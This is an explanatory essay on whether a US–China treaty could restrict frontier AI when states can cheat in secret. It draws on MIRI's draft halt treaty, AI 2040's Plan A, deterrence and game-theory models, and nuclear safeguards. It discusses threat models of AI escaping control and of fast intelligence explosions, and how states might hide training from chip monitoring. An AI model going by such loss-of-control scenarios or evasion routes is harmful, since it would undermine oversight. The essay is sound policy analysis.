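# Can an international treaty restrict frontier AI development if states can cheat in secret?

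## What would a treaty on frontier AI limit, and what would a secret violation be?

A treaty on frontier AI would commit states to restrict work on the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and their successors. No such treaty exists. Several research and campaign groups have proposed one, usually led by the United States and China, because companies there do most of the frontier work. Some of these groups fear losing control of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Others are more concerned about new weapons, mass unemployment, or a race that pushes two nuclear powers towards war. The main objection to all these proposals is that a state could sign and continue the work in secret, in which case the treaty would only make cheating harder without preventing it.

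How strong the objection is depends on what the treaty forbids, and the proposals differ widely. Two are detailed enough to examine. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete treaty text, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit which holds that anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods will probably cause a catastrophe. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by a small forecasting group called AI Futures Project, is a year-by-year scenario of a looser deal called Plan A.

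### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network with a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it responds to any input. In a training run, computers process an enormous amount of data and adjust the parameters a little at a time so that the output improves by some measure. Pre-training comes first and gives the model its general abilities. Post-training then turns it into a usable assistant or agent.

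To train a frontier model, a developer needs specialised chips to do the arithmetic, data to train on, and algorithms. The algorithms are the training methods, including the design of the network, the rule for adjusting its parameters, and the way of choosing data. The developer also needs to run experiments, which use chips too. Before committing to a large run, a company tests ideas in many smaller ones to see which are worth scaling up. A treaty that banned only large training runs would leave these experiments untouched, and developers could keep using them to find better methods.

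The usual measure of a training run is the number of operations (FLOP) in it, an operation being one arithmetic step by a computer. Chips differ in speed, so the proposals count them in H100-equivalents: the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same processing power. Scher and colleagues rate one H100 at 990 trillion operations a second in a standard number format. The size of a run is then

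$$C = N \times s \times u \times t$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $s$ the rated speed of each, $u$ the share of that speed which the developer achieves in practice, and $t$ the time in seconds. Ten thousand H100s at half their rated speed get through 10^25 operations in a little over three weeks. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft, developers had trained about 30 models above that size by 2025, GPT-4 being the earliest.

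The number of operations is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, because better methods give the same capability for less computing power (compute). Scher and colleagues use an estimate that this algorithmic progress has historically cut the operations needed about threefold a year. After four years at that rate, a limit of 10^24 operations would permit a model as capable as one that needs 81 times as many today, or roughly 8 × 10^25.

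### Warning, pace, cap, halt

The mildest proposed agreement would have states warn each other before large training runs. MIRI includes such notice as an early step toward its full treaty, along with periodic disclosures about the most important AI systems and the hardware behind them. A notice requirement would not restrict the training itself, so the violation would be an unannounced run, even one that nobody would have objected to.

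A stronger agreement slows development to a set schedule, and a state violates it by getting ahead of that schedule. Inspectors then need to know roughly how capable each side's models are at a given date, which is harder to establish than how many chips it owns.

A cap sets a limit that no developer may exceed. The latest example is an industry proposal, which binds no state. *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (Fauchet, 2026) describes the proposal, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers agree on common capability limits and stay below them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. Testers can only check a model against a capability cap once the model exists. A cap on training operations applies before training starts, but it becomes less effective as better algorithms let developers reach the same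 capability with fewer operations.

A halt is meant to stop all progress in frontier AI, so it has to cover research as well as training. It gives a state that cheats the most ways to break the rules and, because the other states have stopped, probably the most to gain.

### The MIRI draft: a halt

The Scher and colleagues draft, from November 2025, would postpone superintelligence until developers can build it safely, potentially for decades. Its legal definition of superintelligence is an AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since no inspector can test for that in advance, the working rules are numerical:

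| Size of run (operations) | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Report in advance, approval by US and Chinese inspectors on site, monitoring |
| Post-training above 10^23 | Prohibited |
| Any training above 10^24 | Prohibited |

The post-training limit also covers any further training of models that existed before the treaty, so a state could not legally keep improving an old model at scale. For a monitored run, the developer must hand over its code, give inspectors supervised access to its data, and use only approved techniques. The treaty could exempt self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations.

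The ceiling is low enough that it would have prohibited training two openly available models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations. The drafters chose a low figure because nobody knows at what scale danger begins and because they expect each operation to yield more capability by the time a treaty takes effect.

Verification, the means by which one party gains confidence that another is keeping the rules, depends on monitoring AI chips. States would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored facilities. Chips whose owner and location a state has reported are called declared chips. Splitting a large cluster among several buildings would not evade the rule, because the draft counts chips as one cluster if a fast network links them or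 if they work together on the same job.

The training limits help explain the number 16. At full rated speed, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the pre-training limit of 10^24 operations. At half speed, which is closer to what real training achieves, they would take four. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring therefore could not pre-train a forbidden model quickly. But the same 16 chips at half speed would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 operations in about five months, and chip counting alone would not reveal that violation.

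The research ban is meant to stop algorithmic progress from undermining the treaty's other limits. It covers research on methods that would greatly raise the capability of general-purpose AI or greatly cut the compute it needs, on more efficient AI chips, and on techniques for spreading training across many sites. The treaty would prohibit some of this work and allow some under review. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, which would make the ban easier to police through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

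The United States and China would form the initial Executive Council of a coalition that other states could then join. The council would act by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of a technical body that runs the inspections and updates the thresholds. According to the paper, this scheme would have been technically sufficient at the time of writing, provided the halt came before anyone trained a model that can substantially automate AI research. After that, the treaty would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. A government considering the draft at the end of 2026 would first need to determine whether anyone had already trained such a model.

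### Plan A: a slower climb

Plan A would let development continue. AI Futures Project recommends the plan but does not predict that governments will adopt it. In the plan's scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country first declares its compute, and then all new training pauses. After long negotiations, training resumes under a rule of "total research transparency", which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models. They do not publish the models' parameters, partly because a hidden project could copy a finished model and build on it.

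Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, gives more of the terms. Both governments jointly control the supply of new chips and move nearly all existing ones into data centres that the other side audits. Existing companies continue to train and sell models there, under a capability limit that the two countries raise together. Meanwhile, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. In the mid-2030s, the two countries hold the limit at roughly the level of the most gifted humans and use those AIs to work on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

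Plan A and the MIRI draft treat some research differently. If a laboratory found a training method that halves the compute a model needs, the research would probably be illegal under the MIRI draft. Plan A would allow the research, but the laboratory would violate the deal if it kept the result to itself.

The AI Futures Project has some sympathy for a halt, which it calls Plan S, but thinks even a well-run one would plausibly collapse within a decade or so, and that the risk from hidden projects grows the longer a halt lasts. It says the choice between a halt and Plan A depends on how stable a US–China deal would be and on whether building more capable AI early in the deal helps with safety. Nate Soares of MIRI favors a halt. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as doubting that Plan A would work as written, because humans who work with AIs on alignment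 are likely to converge on wrong answers and proceed anyway.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has plenty of detail on making compute visible to governments but no decision procedures, and is therefore half a deal. This criticism seems fair, and it bears directly on cheating. If the ceiling moves every year, somebody has to decide where it is, and until they do, two governments can disagree in good faith about whether a model breaks the rules. The MIRI draft avoids most of this problem by fixing numbers and specifying who may change them.

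### Cheating, breaking out, leaving, never joining

A secret violation is forbidden work that a party to the treaty does and hides. It could involve an undeclared data centre, though Plan A estimates that the two governments could locate all but 1.5% of existing chips. It could also involve declared chips running something other than what inspectors believe, or a research team working on methods it should have dropped or published. The MIRI draft treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt at superintelligence, so the accuser doesn't have to prove what the project was for.

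A company might cheat without its government's knowledge. Under the MIRI draft, a state must not permit forbidden training anywhere in its jurisdiction, and must stop and report any it discovers. A government that does so has complied with the treaty, but if it finds out and says nothing, the state itself commits a covert violation.

In an open breach, a party openly stops complying, for instance by expelling the inspectors and using the monitored chips for forbidden training. Better detection does little here because the breach is already visible. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and rely instead on export controls and enforcement (what parties do to stop, punish or deter a violation). They also concede that if the chips still exist, breakout (a fast push to the forbidden capability) may be too quick for others to stop. If states scrapped the chips and the factories that make them,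 a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

The danger is larger under Plan A, where the stock of chips keeps growing. Tom Davidson estimates the effect in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Total compute rises about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. On the plan's own estimate, each tenfold increase makes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster. The process would therefore be about 25 times faster by 2033 and 600 times faster by 2040. If it would originally have taken a year, it might take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. So a policy that keeps hidden projects relatively small can make an open breach worse. To address this, the plan would have each side's new data centres destroyed if the deal ends.

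The MIRI draft lets a state withdraw with 12 months' notice, during which the coalition may take steps to ensure that the state does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. A government that wants to leave in order to race has little reason to follow this process, and might prefer to prepare in secret and announce its departure late.

A state that never joined the treaty does not violate it, whatever AI it builds. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but no one else was restricted, they estimated that the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Full compliance by both countries would not prevent this.

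### What "meaningfully restrict" could mean

People who argue about whether such a treaty could work often use different tests, and a treaty might pass one test but fail another.

The most demanding test of a treaty is whether it stops everyone from reaching the forbidden capability for as long as it lasts. The MIRI draft aims for this, and ranks the creation of a single superintelligence with a mass thermonuclear exchange. On that view, one successful secret project is total failure, however many others the treaty stopped, and making cheating harder helps little unless it becomes too hard for anyone.

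Delay is easier to achieve, and it comes in degrees. Plan A aims for ten years, but a treaty that added only three could still be worth having if people used the time to make the technology safer. If a secret project eventually succeeds, that doesn't show that the treaty failed by this standard, which depends on how much sooner the project would have succeeded without it.

Governments that worry mainly about each other may care most about whether any secret project stays behind the lawful ones, since a hidden laboratory two years behind the open frontier gives its owner no decisive advantage. Plan A does better than a halt on this test. Its lawful projects keep advancing with far more chips, so a hidden project has to advance faster than they do to get ahead, whereas under a halt any progress beyond the frozen lawful frontier puts a hidden project in the lead. But the hidden laboratory can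 also use the algorithms that Plan A publishes.

The relative test and the delay test can conflict. If both powers agree to a ten-year delay and one cheats so that it is delayed by only eight, the world gains eight years but the honest party loses the race. A defence ministry deciding whether to sign will probably have this case in mind, and an average gain for the world does not remove its concern about losing.

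### Where governments stood in early December 2026

No government has accepted a binding international limit on frontier AI. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The account from China's state news agency, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), matches the American one on both points, though the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

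Other leaders went further in their statements, calling for pacing and coordination at the United Nations that month. Aguirre (2026) welcomed these calls in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* but insisted that practical solutions were needed. His organisation, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Heads of state also issued a joint statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", around the same time.

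Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. But Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is the most specific result, but neither side has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It also would not restrict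 the training of any model.

Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, and in the week of the summit the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The second stage of MIRI's staged path includes a communication channel and advance notice of large training runs. The two governments have a channel but have not promised each other advance notice, which is the weakest of the four kinds of agreement. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs the main unresolved issue.

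## Is raising the cost of cheating enough?

People who want the United States to race for superintelligence tend to regard a treaty as naive. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out their reasoning in order to attack it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage, and writes that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". If so, each side would need to be nearly certain that the other had stopped, and the racers assume that inspections cannot provide that certainty. Inspections, chip controls and sanctions would then only make a secret project harder and riskier, and a government that expects to dominate its rivals would accept any difficulty or risk.

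Wagman (2026), who favours an agreement, concedes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that perfect verification is impossible. A former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, she wants to make cheating detectable enough, and damaging enough to the cheater, that states are better off complying. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic about inspection. They place AI in a "dead zone" for traditional arms control, because its civilian and military uses look alike and depend on each other, in the expert essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

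Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has also shifted his position. In 2024, he called on a coalition of democracies to seek "robust military superiority" through AI, as Katzke and Futerman note. By September 2026, Wagman reports, he was proposing to pace frontier development, eventually with China.

### What it would take to deter a secret project

Whether a breakable treaty can still hold depends on what a government would gain and risk by breaking it. As a rough model, cheating pays if

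$$(1-d)\,s\,V - C - d\,P > 0$$

where $d$ is the chance of timely detection, $s$ the chance that an undetected project succeeds, $V$ the value of the prize, $C$ the cost of the project and $P$ the penalty if others find it. Keeping the rules counts as zero. Solving for $d$ gives the detection rate at which cheating stops paying:

$$d^* = \frac{sV - C}{sV + P}$$

Suppose a project has an even chance of success ($s = 0.5$) and a cost of 5, in arbitrary units. If the prize is worth 100 and the penalty is 20, cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below about 0.64. If the prize is worth 1,000 and the penalty stays the same, that threshold rises to about 0.95. The table gives the threshold for other prizes and penalties.

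| Value of the prize | No penalty | Penalty of 20 | Penalty of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.96 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. As the prize grows, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating approaches 100%, and a penalty that would deter cheating for a small prize does little to deter it for a large one. So the racers are right if the prize has unlimited value. For any finite prize, some combination of detection and penalty is enough, though it may not be achievable in practice.

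The model also supports a narrower version of their complaint, that the project's cost is a weak deterrent. With a prize of 1,000, a penalty of 20 and a 50% chance of detection, a state expects to gain 235 by cheating. To remove that gain by raising costs alone, the treaty would have to make the project 48 times as expensive. Reducing the project's chance of success would also work, but only if it fell from 50% to below 3%.

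Several moderate obstacles together deter cheating much better. If the chance of detection is 80% and a hidden project has only a 10% chance of success, the expected gain from cheating is slightly negative, even with the same small penalty and no increase in cost. A treaty's designers therefore don't need any single measure to be close to perfect, but they do need the measures to fail for different reasons. Otherwise, one trick could defeat two measures at once, for example by evading the inspectors and also giving the project enough chips.

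### How delay adds to detection

Expense matters more when it slows the cheater down. A state that can hide only a third as many chips needs about three times as long for the same training run, which gives the other side more time to find it. If inspectors have a 30% chance of discovering a project each year, they catch a one-year project 30% of the time. A three-year project has to escape discovery three years in a row, which happens with probability $0.7^3$, or about 34%, so they catch it about 66% of the time.

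That is just enough to deter a state in the example with a prize of 100, where the threshold was 64%. With a prize of 1,000, the project would have to last about eight and a half years to deter the state. A treaty that only slows a secret project can therefore still deter it, but the delay has to be long if the prize is large.

The calculation assumes that an undiscovered project has the same chance of being found every year, which probably overstates the inspectors' chances. Suppose that half of all possible projects have a 60% chance of discovery each year, and the other half are hidden too well ever to be found. The average chance in the first year is still 30%, but after three years inspectors have caught only 47% of the projects, and they will never catch more than half. A government would presumably start a project only if it believed the project was one of the well-hidden ones.

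Discovery must also come early enough to matter. This problem has come up in discussions of "mutual assured AI malfunction", a proposal that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. The threat works only if a state can tell how far its rival has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that judging a rival's progress is harder than the proposal's supporters acknowledge. A treaty's inspectors would see more than spies do, but they could still find a building full of chips in the month after it had produced what its owner wanted, which counts as a failure to detect in the formula.

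### Would a cheat want the prize?

So far we have taken $V$, the value the cheating government hopes to gain, as given. There are two reasons to doubt that it is as large as the racers suppose.

One is nuclear weapons. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI will not give any state a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, or a perfect defence against retaliation. Nobody could test such a system realistically, and the defender can use decoys, move its weapons around and keep control systems off networks. Even with a huge economic and conventional military lead, a state could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. If Fearon is right, a state might gain a great deal from a secret project but still fall well short of "complete dominance".

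But the decision to cheat depends on what leaders believe about the prize. A government that wrongly believes the prize is worth 1,000 is as hard to deter as one that is right to believe it. Karl Mueller argues similarly in the same collection that even if a disarming first strike is not technically feasible, fear that a rival is close to one could lead a state to act.

The other reason is that the winner might lose control of what it has built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, but they argue that anyone who believes AI would give a decisive advantage should fear losing control more because of that belief. An AI able to defeat every other military could also defeat the military of the state that built it. Such an advantage would also probably require very fast progress, since rivals could otherwise keep up, and that speed would leave little time to work out how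 to control each new system. Secrecy and haste would increase the risk of losing control.

The prize in the formula can therefore be negative. Suppose a state values a superintelligence it controls at 1,000 and one it doesn't control at −5,000. With a 90% chance of control, the project's success is worth 900 − 500 = 400 on average, and the state gains by cheating as long as the chance of detection is below about 89%. With an 80% chance of control, success is worth −200, so the state would not build a superintelligence even with no chance of detection.

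A fairly small change in the estimated chance of control thus does more here to deter cheating than a large improvement in inspection. That is encouraging for a treaty between governments that share the fear of losing control. But governments will disagree about the risk, and the one most confident that it can stay in control is the most likely to cheat. Estimates may also change during the treaty, particularly if safety research makes control easier. That could make cheating more attractive, although it would also make successful cheating less dangerous to everyone else.

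Fear of losing control doesn't always favour restraint either. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America holds back, which it regards as equally bad. A government that cares only about avoiding the worst outcome will build, since that carries the smaller risk. A treaty changes the decision if it brings the chance of a successful Chinese project below 10%, even if it can't bring it to zero.

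### The temptation to be slightly ahead

Even if both governments dread superintelligence, each would still want slightly better AI than the treaty allows. They would set the limit where the benefits of more capable AI no longer seem worth the shared danger. Going slightly over that limit would add very little net harm, but the government that did so would get all of the advantage over its rival. If both governments become more afraid, they will agree on a lower limit and face the same temptation there.

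This claim about incentives seems right wherever capability and danger both rise smoothly. It is weaker if an AI might escape control at some unknown level of capability, because even a small advance could then be fatal. Governments also sometimes keep commitments when breaking them would benefit them, because they care about their reputation or because officials take the law seriously. It would be unwise for such an important treaty to rely on such restraint, but a model that leaves it out will predict too much cheating.

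Going slightly over the limit also brings a small prize. Suppose the prize is worth 20, and the attempt costs 1 and works 90% of the time if nobody notices. With the earlier penalty of 20, a detection chance above about 45% would deter it, compared with 95% for the prize of 1,000. But a model slightly over the limit is harder to notice than an undeclared data centre, and other states might not impose the full penalty for it. Each side may suspect the other of going slightly over and do the same. The effective limit would then gradually rise, even if no state had sought dominance.

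This matters more under Plan A than under the MIRI draft, which sets fixed numbers. Plan A's limit moves, and a state can be a little ahead of it in ways that are hard to prove. The MIRI draft's ceiling is low enough that small violations probably wouldn't be disastrous, but it also forbids more useful AI, which gives states more reason to violate it.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

The formula models one state on its own. Whether a state wants to cheat also depends on what it expects the other state to do, and most of the debate about this uses two simple games.

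In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, even though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual cheating. A treaty can then survive only if outside penalties change the payoffs. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, and the rabbit if not. Babic and Wong (2026) think that competition over AI between countries resembles a stag hunt more than a race, and that part of the reward for cooperating is avoiding disastrous mistakes.

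Katzke and Futerman reach the same view through a different argument and call the situation a "trust dilemma". A race could bring war between great powers, loss of control, or a dangerous concentration of power at home, so an informed state should race only if it thinks its rival will. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, likewise hold that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state.

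The payoffs determine which game the two powers are playing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research institute RAND, derives the condition that separates the possible games. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In the model, two countries each choose between careful and accelerated development, and exactly one of them gets AGI first. The winner receives $A$ and the other country receives a smaller amount, $B$. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance drops to $x$, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both also face a shared expected harm, written here as $H$, from accidents, misuse or war.

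If the rival is careful, a country that accelerates gains

$$G = (0.5 - x)(A - B)$$

and loses $H$. When $G$ is larger than $H$, acceleration is always the better choice and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When $H$ is larger, the game is a stag hunt. If the rival accelerates, the harm will happen anyway, so the best response in both cases is to accelerate too.

To see the difference, let $A$ be 100, $B$ be 20 and $x$ be 0.2, which makes $G$ equal to 24. The payoffs to one country are then:

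| What the two countries do | Shared harm of 10 | Shared harm of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 74 | 44 |
| It is careful while the rival accelerates | 26 | −4 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |

With a harm of 10, a country gains 14 by accelerating against a careful rival. With a harm of 40, it loses 16.

The same payoffs show how much trust a stag hunt requires. A country should be careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful exceeds $G/H$. In the right-hand column, that threshold is 24/40, or 60%. If the harm were 240, the threshold would be 10%. This agrees with an argument by Katzke and Futerman that the worse a race would be for everyone, the less confidence each side needs, so verification could support a treaty even if it were far from perfect. In the left-hand column, the ratio is above 1, so no amount of trust is enough.

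Making cheating harder can therefore remove a country's incentive to cheat on a rival it trusts to comply, even if cheating is still possible. Suppose the harm is 10, so that the countries begin in a prisoner's dilemma, but a treaty forces any accelerated project to work in hiding with few chips. If this raises the careful country's chance of being first from 20% to 40%, $G$ falls from 24 to 8. That is less than the harm, so the game becomes a stag hunt in which each side needs to be 80% confident that the other will comply.

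The model's assumptions limit what we can conclude from it. It assumes that one country will certainly build AGI, so its careful option resembles Plan A much more than a halt. It also gives both countries the same information and the same view of the risks, which Abraham and colleagues list among its limitations. If Washington thinks the harm is 40 and Beijing thinks it is 10, their payoffs differ, and Washington may offer restraint in good faith to a government that would do better by exploiting it.

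How close the competitors are also matters. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that a truce makes more sense in a close race, because cooperation can help both powers reach transformative AI at about the same time and so preserve the balance between them. That is a good reason to sign a treaty. But if the race is close, a small hidden lead after signing could decide who gets there first.

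Repeated play can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, since a player who cheats now can expect punishment later. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI fits this badly because it arrives once and ends the game, so there may be no later round in which to punish the winner. In their repeated version, where each country keeps to one strategy throughout, restraint holds if its benefit in each round before AGI arrives is large enough to offset the temptation to cheat. With the left-hand payoffs above, where the temptation is 14, that benefit has to exceed about 1.6 per round if the chance of AGI arriving in each round is 10%, and 14 if the chance is 50%. Restraint would be easier to maintain while AGI still looked distant, so two governments that waited for proof that it was close would be negotiating at a worse time.

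### When suspicion is enough to break a treaty

In a stag hunt, a state may cheat without wanting to dominate anyone, because it thinks, rightly or wrongly, that the other has started. The formula for a single state leaves this out. Wagman writes that if Beijing holds its developers back while believing that American laboratories are secretly advancing, it has every reason to defect. Babic and Wong warn of an escalatory spiral that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other.

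Good monitoring therefore has to clear the innocent as well as catch the guilty. Suppose that one government thinks there is a 5% chance that the other is cheating. Its monitoring raises an alarm in 80% of cases where there is a secret project, and in 10% of cases where there is none. If the alarm sounds, the chance of cheating rises to

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.30$$

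The alarm is more likely to be false than true, but it has lowered the government's confidence in its rival from 95% to 70%. That is enough to keep the treaty going in the stag hunt that needed 60%, but not in the one that needed 80%, where even a false alarm ends the treaty. If the rival hears about the alarm, it also has to consider that the first government may now be about to cheat.

More sensitive monitoring would not fix this if it also produced more false alarms. A second, independent check would help if the accused state allowed it quickly. Once accused, a state has an interest in proving its innocence, which is unusual in arms control, where inspected states often prefer to show as little as possible. The secrets it would reveal in doing so are a separate problem.

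It is hard to estimate how much suspicion a treaty can survive. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when states are unsure what their rivals can do, and suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that speed leads companies and countries to cut corners. A treaty with weak monitoring would combine both problems, because it would prolong the uncertainty that worries Kreps, and anyone who broke it would be working hurriedly and in secret.

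Doubts about whether the treaty will last can have the same effect as doubts about the other side. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites Plan A's own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were spread evenly, that would be a little over 6% a year. A government that accepted the estimate might start a small hidden project as insurance, even if it wanted the treaty to last and believed its rival was honest. If the rival found the project, it could not easily tell whether it was insurance or an attempt to win.

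Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They think that trust would grow as each side watched the other keep the rules, and that the prospect of war might be enough to enforce them. They could well be right about two governments that both see a race as disastrous and know that the other does too. But they assume the shared understanding that a treaty would have to create, and their approach offers little protection if a new leader on one side sees the race differently.

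### Why a good compliance record can mislead

A more practical reply to the objection is that states generally keep their treaties. By the 1990s, scholars known as the managerial school had found that compliance with international agreements was high and punishment was rare. They concluded that most violations come from vague wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances, and that governments should treat them as problems to manage. Two of these scholars, Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, argued that a state is deterred from deliberately violating a treaty if it is likely to be caught, even without sanctions, because it can expect to gain less.

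The formula partly supports their view. Even without a penalty, detection can deter cheating, but only if the chance of detection is above 90% for a prize of 100 and above 99% for a prize of 1,000.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance with treaties was high but argued that this may only show that the treaties required little of states. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the orchestras in her district. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts about the same number of mistakes, and decides that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that her orchestras switched to easier music. Governments similarly choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect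 everyone to break.

On their account, the punishment a treaty needs depends on its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty needs heavier punishment because the temptation to cheat rises faster with depth than the benefit of keeping the treaty. In their numerical example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to support a cut of 5%, but even a threat to retaliate forever cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

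The history of arms control gives Downs and colleagues some support. The Soviet-American SALT agreements of the 1970s largely permitted what each side already planned to build. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which Downs and colleagues describe as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made, had more compliance problems than any other. Japan broke it systematically and often in secret. The United States missed most of these violations, and American officials did little about those they knew of. Some later treaties fit the argument less well. START, for example, cut nuclear warheads by 40% and had no enforcement provisions, though Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system whose plans they would use as a baseline no longer existed.

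If the United States and China promised, as an early step, to warn each other of large training runs, both would probably comply, because they would give up little by doing so. Several years of perfect compliance would help officials get to know each other and test their communication channels, but it would be weak evidence that either government would obey a halt, which is about as demanding as a treaty on frontier AI can be.

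The link between a treaty's depth and the punishment it needs doesn't hold in every case. Downs and colleagues derive it for games like the prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by exploiting the other's restraint. In a stag hunt, a treaty can require an enormous change of behaviour and still leave little temptation to cheat, since neither side wants to race alone. A halt between two governments that both feared superintelligence might need less punishment than a modest tariff agreement. If only one of them feared it, the halt would need more than any arms control treaty has had. The record of weapons treaties calls for the same caution, since many of their members never wanted the weapons they gave up.

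## What did nuclear treaties do about secret programmes?

Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) never tried to build a bomb. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) identifies seven that did try while they were members: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. Only North Korea succeeded, and it announced its withdrawal from the treaty several years before it had a weapon. The lesson for an AI treaty depends on what stopped the other six and how much inspectors contributed.

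The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, allowed five states to keep their nuclear weapons. Every other member promised never to make any, and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that promise through inspections and measurements known as safeguards.

### Counting the material

The hardest part of making a nuclear weapon is getting the fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosion. Less than 1% of natural uranium is U-235, the fissile type. Enrichment plants usually use fast-spinning centrifuges to raise that share to about 3–5% for power stations and about 90% for weapons. The same machines can do both. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant can separate it from the used fuel.

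Safeguards therefore track the material. Each state declares the location and amount of its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors check the declaration by counting items, weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to laboratories. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. The American Nuclear Society reports that around 2020 the agency had 24,800 seals and 1,563 cameras in place and made about 3,000 field visits a year. Baker puts the agency's verification budget for 2022 at roughly $150 million, which is small by military standards.

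Industrial measurements never balance exactly, so inspectors need a rule for how large a discrepancy must be to matter. They use the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in the process. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, lists the current values as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium (20% or more), and 75 kg of U-235 in uranium below that level.

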